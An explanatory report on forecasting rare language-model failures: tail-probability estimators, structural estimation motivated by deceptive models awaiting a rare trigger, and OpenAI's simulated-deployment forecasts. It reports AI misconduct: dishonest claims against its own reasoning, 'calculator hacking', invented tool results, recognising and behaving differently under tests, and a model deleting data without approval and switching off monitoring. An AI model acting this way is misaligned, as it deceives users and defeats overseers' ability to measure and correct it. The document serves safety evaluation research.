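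They then used some of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The predictions were close, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the 7,725 requests for estimation and the other 70% for checking, so nearly every request in the checking set was a rewording of one in the estimation set. The checking set was also only 2.3 times as large. Forecasting for new topics and a million times as many users would be much harder.

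### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Researchers need to score estimators' errors to choose between them, but the obvious scores are misleading. If the true probability is 1 in a million, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times too high and an estimate of zero is useless for safety, yet the first has 81 times the squared error of the second. Jones and colleagues measured error in orders of magnitude, which avoids this problem but is undefined when the estimate is zero.

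Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that handles zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

the integral from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. The rule is proper, meaning that reporting an honest estimate gives the lowest penalty on average. The penalties below omit ε and use units that make the size of q irrelevant.

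| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

The choice of α changed which method performed best. Parulekar and Liu used a benchmark by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, in which the rare event is a small language model choosing a particular next word, with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over the input text often found no input that triggered the event and returned zero. A method that recombines the model's internal activations, as if their parts were independent, never returned zero but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of sequential sampling on the activations, was less biased but varied more from word to word. It performed best on two of the three models and tied on the third when α was 1.5, but the recombination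 method performed best when α was 2.

A developer preparing a safety claim has good reason to prefer the larger α, but should fix it before seeing the results, because otherwise the developer could choose the penalty that makes a particular method win. The true values also need checking, because Wu and Hilton obtained them from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion turned up only about four times, so its "true" probability could easily be off by a factor of two.

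### Estimating without a failing input

For probabilities far below 1 in a billion, even a well-aimed search may find no failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, written by a non-profit group that studies the theory of AI safety, argues that researchers should learn to estimate the probability from the structure of the network instead. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is

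(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰,

and nobody needs to find an input that activates all 20.

One reason for this approach is the worry that a model might deceive its testers. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could pass a great many tests, but very rarely it would probably mistake a test for real use and act harmfully. Estimating that tiny probability could distinguish it from a harmless model, which would take a catastrophic action even more rarely. A rough estimate would be enough if it showed that some conditions lead the model to act harmfully on purpose.

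The true probability depends on how the features relate to each other. If one kind of input, occurring once in a million, activates all 20 at once, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and the calculation is wrong by at least 34 orders of magnitude. The Alignment Research Center gives an example of the same problem. One layer of a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no value, and the next layer calculates it again and checks that the two agree, which they always do. A method that models the layers one at a time, without accounting for the fact that both do the same calculation, treats the two values as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

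The centre acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. Later work has made progress on simpler networks. According to Parulekar and Liu, researchers led by Wu developed a method in 2026 that needs no samples and can outperform plain sampling, including on rare events. It works on wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, but a trained language model's weights are far from random.

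An estimate made this way would still apply to only one distribution of inputs. The centre considers a deceptive system that knows it will one day meet a particular signal, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved. If the testers cannot produce that signal, their distribution gives it almost no probability, and the estimated risk stays low even if the system is certain to act when the signal comes.

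## OpenAI's simulation of a deployment before release

The estimates of rare failures depended heavily on the prompts, which researchers had written or generated themselves. A company whose chatbot is already in use can take its prompts from real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a new model. OpenAI had the new model answer messages that users had sent to the old one, counted the bad replies, and later compared the counts with what the new model did after release.

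The method takes the operational profile from a record of how people used the previous model, rather than guessing it. It still assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and that the new model will behave the same way in the simulation as in real use. The comparison after release tests both assumptions together.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

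1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. Give each shortened conversation to the new model, which writes the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, and have a language model grade every reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
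5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax return, and the simulation samples the third. GPT-5.4 then receives the first two questions with GPT-5.2's answers, and answers the third itself. It writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how a user would react to its answers. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

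OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first removed account details and other identifying information. The team then forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of harmful content, such as hate speech and help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team froze its forecasts before looking at the real rates.

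GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies both in the simulation and after release. This makes the two rates comparable, but any misbehaviour the grader overlooks is missing from both.

### Forecasts and real rates

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one did. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI has written that error rates on one such set are "not representative of average production traffic". A score on the set therefore does not estimate how often the model will misbehave in production, but a change in the score may show whether that rate will rise or fall.

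They could compare the directions of change for nine kinds of harmful content at each of three changes of model, which makes 27 cases.

| Real change in the rate | Cases | Direction right, simulation | Direction right, Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong involved extremist content. Every model scored perfectly on those prompts, so they could not show a change. The simulation did not have this ceiling because its prompts were not a fixed list of old failures.

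The first row sorts the cases by how much the real rate changed, but before release a developer knows only the predicted change. Judging by the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is still a good record, and it is closer to what a developer could rely on.

The forecast rates also tracked the real ones. Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours at three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But much of this comes from the fact that common misbehaviour stays common and rare misbehaviour stays rare. The published rates for GPT-5.4 are enough to check how well the assumption of no change does by the same measures:

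| Forecast of GPT-5.4's 20 rates | Correlation on a log scale | Median error | Within a factor of 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.88 | 1.5-fold | 15 of 20 | 21-fold |
| GPT-5.2's real rates, unchanged | 0.87 | 1.5-fold | 13 of 20 | 5-fold |

The simulation's forecasts were also too low more often than too high, by 12 to 7 with one exact match.

### The test against no change

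For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of bad replies that the real model went on to give. For a rare behaviour with real rate q, a simulated forecast p and an old rate b, the simulation's penalty per reply exceeds that of the old rate by approximately

q × ln(b/p) − (b − p).

A negative result favours the simulation. Because q multiplies the logarithm, an error on a common behaviour counts for far more than an equally large error on a rare one. Three behaviours decided the result for GPT-5.4:

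| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Real rate | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marked as untrue | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| The other 17 together | | | | +5.4 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, which the assumption of no change could not predict. On the first two behaviours, however, it did worse on balance than that assumption. Overall, the p-value was 0.66, meaning that a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two thirds of the time. The test therefore gives no evidence of an advantage, though with only 20 behaviours it could easily miss a modest one.

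The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. It later found two mistakes. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. The other, a rate copied as 74 instead of 267.7, had made the simulation look too good compared with the assumption of no change.

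| Version of the forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release were not significantly better than either alternative. Williams and colleagues publish all three rows and write that nobody should call the last result confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is less careful. It compares the simulation with the alternatives only on the large changes, and it calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered without mentioning the revision after release.

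Comparing the simulation with the assumption of no change is also unfair on the behaviours that changed greatly, because there the assumption is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed this much, but on only 3 of the 9 that did not.

### A forecast that was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a form of cheating that appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. At that rate, a billion replies would contain 352,000 cases instead of the forecast 17,000.

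A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users have different conversations from the old model's, or because the simulation treats the model differently from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had really held with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / forecast).

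The first factor compares the real service with the simulation on the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the test environment. The second factor compares different conversations in the same environment. It was never larger than about 2.5 in either direction, so for calculator hacking the first factor must have been at least 8.

Most of the largest errors had the same cause. The team suspects that the main fault was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, and reports that it has since fixed this. The cause is surprising, because the obvious objection to the method is that people use a better model differently. It is also encouraging, because a company can repair its own test environment but can't control its users.

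The full calculation needs the new model's real conversations, so a developer can do it only after release. Before release, the developer can do part of it by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with the model's known rates. If the simulation shows calculator hacking at only a tenth of the real rate for GPT-5.2, the developer should not trust the simulation's figure for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the forecast by ten would be only a rough correction, since the simulation may be off by a different factor for the next model, just as a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades.

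Conversations also change over time, though they matter less for the largest errors. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that variation came from adjustments OpenAI made after release, such as new standing instructions to the model. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and concluded that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

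### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for coding agents. One task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, databases and websites, many of which have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, this model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. OpenAI measured realism by showing GPT-5.4 the real and simulated continuations of the same session and asking it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these sources and 49.5% of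 the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is a strong result against one judge, but the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge's instructions, so a new or more capable judge might do better. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions and found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars". When GPT-5.5 took over the same sessions, it misbehaved more in most categories.

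### The conversations left out

The main results apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers sampled conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, as well as conversations by employees and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. They also excluded Codex, the coding agent, and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. Conversations with attached files were left out because the team's software could not process them.

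Some of these gaps probably matter for safety. A person planning a crime has a reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse permission to share data, and agents that can delete files work mostly outside ordinary chat. Suppose the sampled conversations are 60% of all use and contain 10 bad replies per 100,000, while the rest contain 50. The overall rate is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 per 100,000,

or 2.6 times the forecast, even if the forecast is perfect for the conversations it covers.

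The forecasts also depend on the products staying much the same. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new tool that attracts new kinds of requests.

### Behaviour too rare to find

The audit after GPT-5.4's release looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. To say how rare an undiscovered behaviour must then be, the team had to decide how many examples the audit needs. It assumed that the audit would always find a behaviour with at least 10 examples in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new kinds to find. It allowed a total error probability of 5%, or 0.5% for each kind. The smallest detectable rate θ is then the one for which

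P(fewer than 10 examples in 700,000) = 0.5%.

This happens when the expected number of examples is 20, so θ is 20 / 700,000, or 0.00286%. The rule of three gives a rate almost seven times lower, but it assumes that one example is enough and that the auditors know what they are looking for.

In a billion conversations, a behaviour just below this threshold would occur about 28,600 times. The threshold also depends on the audit catching every behaviour with 10 examples. If the audit needed 100, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%, or 182,000 cases in a billion conversations. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a retrospective test in which it found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, in GPT-5.1's simulated replies.

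OpenAI puts the lower limit for forecasting known behaviours at about 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5,000 in a billion. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest adding a form of importance sampling, but this works only if the old conversations contain something that triggers the failure.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell tests from real use, test results sample its behaviour only in situations that look like tests, which may be a tiny part of what it meets in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model follows its developers' intentions.

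Williams and colleagues measured the problem for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering, both for remarks that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model's overseers might watch or judge it.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Remarks about an alignment test | Metagaming |
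|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

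Suppose a model never misbehaves in a conversation it takes for a test, and misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 of the others. If it recognises 99% of a test suite, its failure rate on the suite is 1 in 100,000. In real use, where it takes about 5% of conversations for tests, the rate is 95 in 100,000. A simulation in which the model also took 5% of conversations for tests would give the right rate. A bound on a system's behaviour in tests does not extend to real use if the system behaves differently when untested.

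The similar percentages in the first two rows show only that the copy of GPT-5.2 labeled simulated and real conversations "test" about equally often. GPT-5.2 might still have been able to tell them apart. Finding out whether a model can do so requires showing it both and asking, as the team did with the coding sessions. The simulated figures are also slightly lower than the real ones. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply attributed this to tool errors and other surprises, which prompt the model to wonder whether it is in a test. Conversations without working tools contain fewer such surprises.

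More recently, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that models can recognize simulated deployments, as they can ordinary tests. An inconsistency in a simulated tool's response can reveal that the environment is artificial, and newer models are better at noticing. It also reported that, in a separate study, models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. An analyst therefore can't correct for this recognition by assuming that models always behave better in tests than in real use.

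### Public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't sample its users' conversations, so the team tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. The newer models answered 100,000 of these conversations. The forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the forecasts used recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

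*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that, across five models, forecasts from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates on the paper's scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of those rates. The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours linked to tool use, such as calculator hacking and misstating tool results. WildChat contains little tool use. About two thirds of its conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. It is more useful for ordinary chat, where requests have changed less.

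An outsider also can't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, which the graders used to judge dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the main study, a difference that chance could explain. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, and it roughly tripled in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of these models had also been ranked using Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. This might mean that everyday behaviour predicts behaviour in extreme situations or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, that ordinary faults such as invented facts dominate both scores. They acknowledge that an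 OpenAI judge could favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### System cards and outside checks

OpenAI has used the method in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, since GPT-5.4. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in recent GPT-5.4 conversations and reported the rates of forbidden content. It warned that both the traffic and its own processing change over time. The GPT-5.6 card has separate forecasts for ChatGPT traffic and OpenAI's internal traffic.

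According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, OpenAI's internal simulation found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would neither expect nor accept. These actions include deleting cloud data without approval and switching off monitoring systems, though OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the card as evidence that the model overrides users' restrictions and has a problem with lying. The forecast is somewhat more credible because its results reflect badly on OpenAI, but it is not an independent check.

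The method has received little independent scrutiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the limits that the researchers listed. It reports the 92% success rate on large changes but omits the failed comparison with the assumption of no change. It also says that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested", which goes further than the measurements support.

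For a proper check, someone outside OpenAI would have to draw the conversations, grade the replies and compare the rates before the company sees them. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026 to examine its work, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They can receive unreleased models, evaluation data and access to monitoring systems as each assessment requires, which is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so the forecasts for ChatGPT still depend on OpenAI's own sampling and grading.
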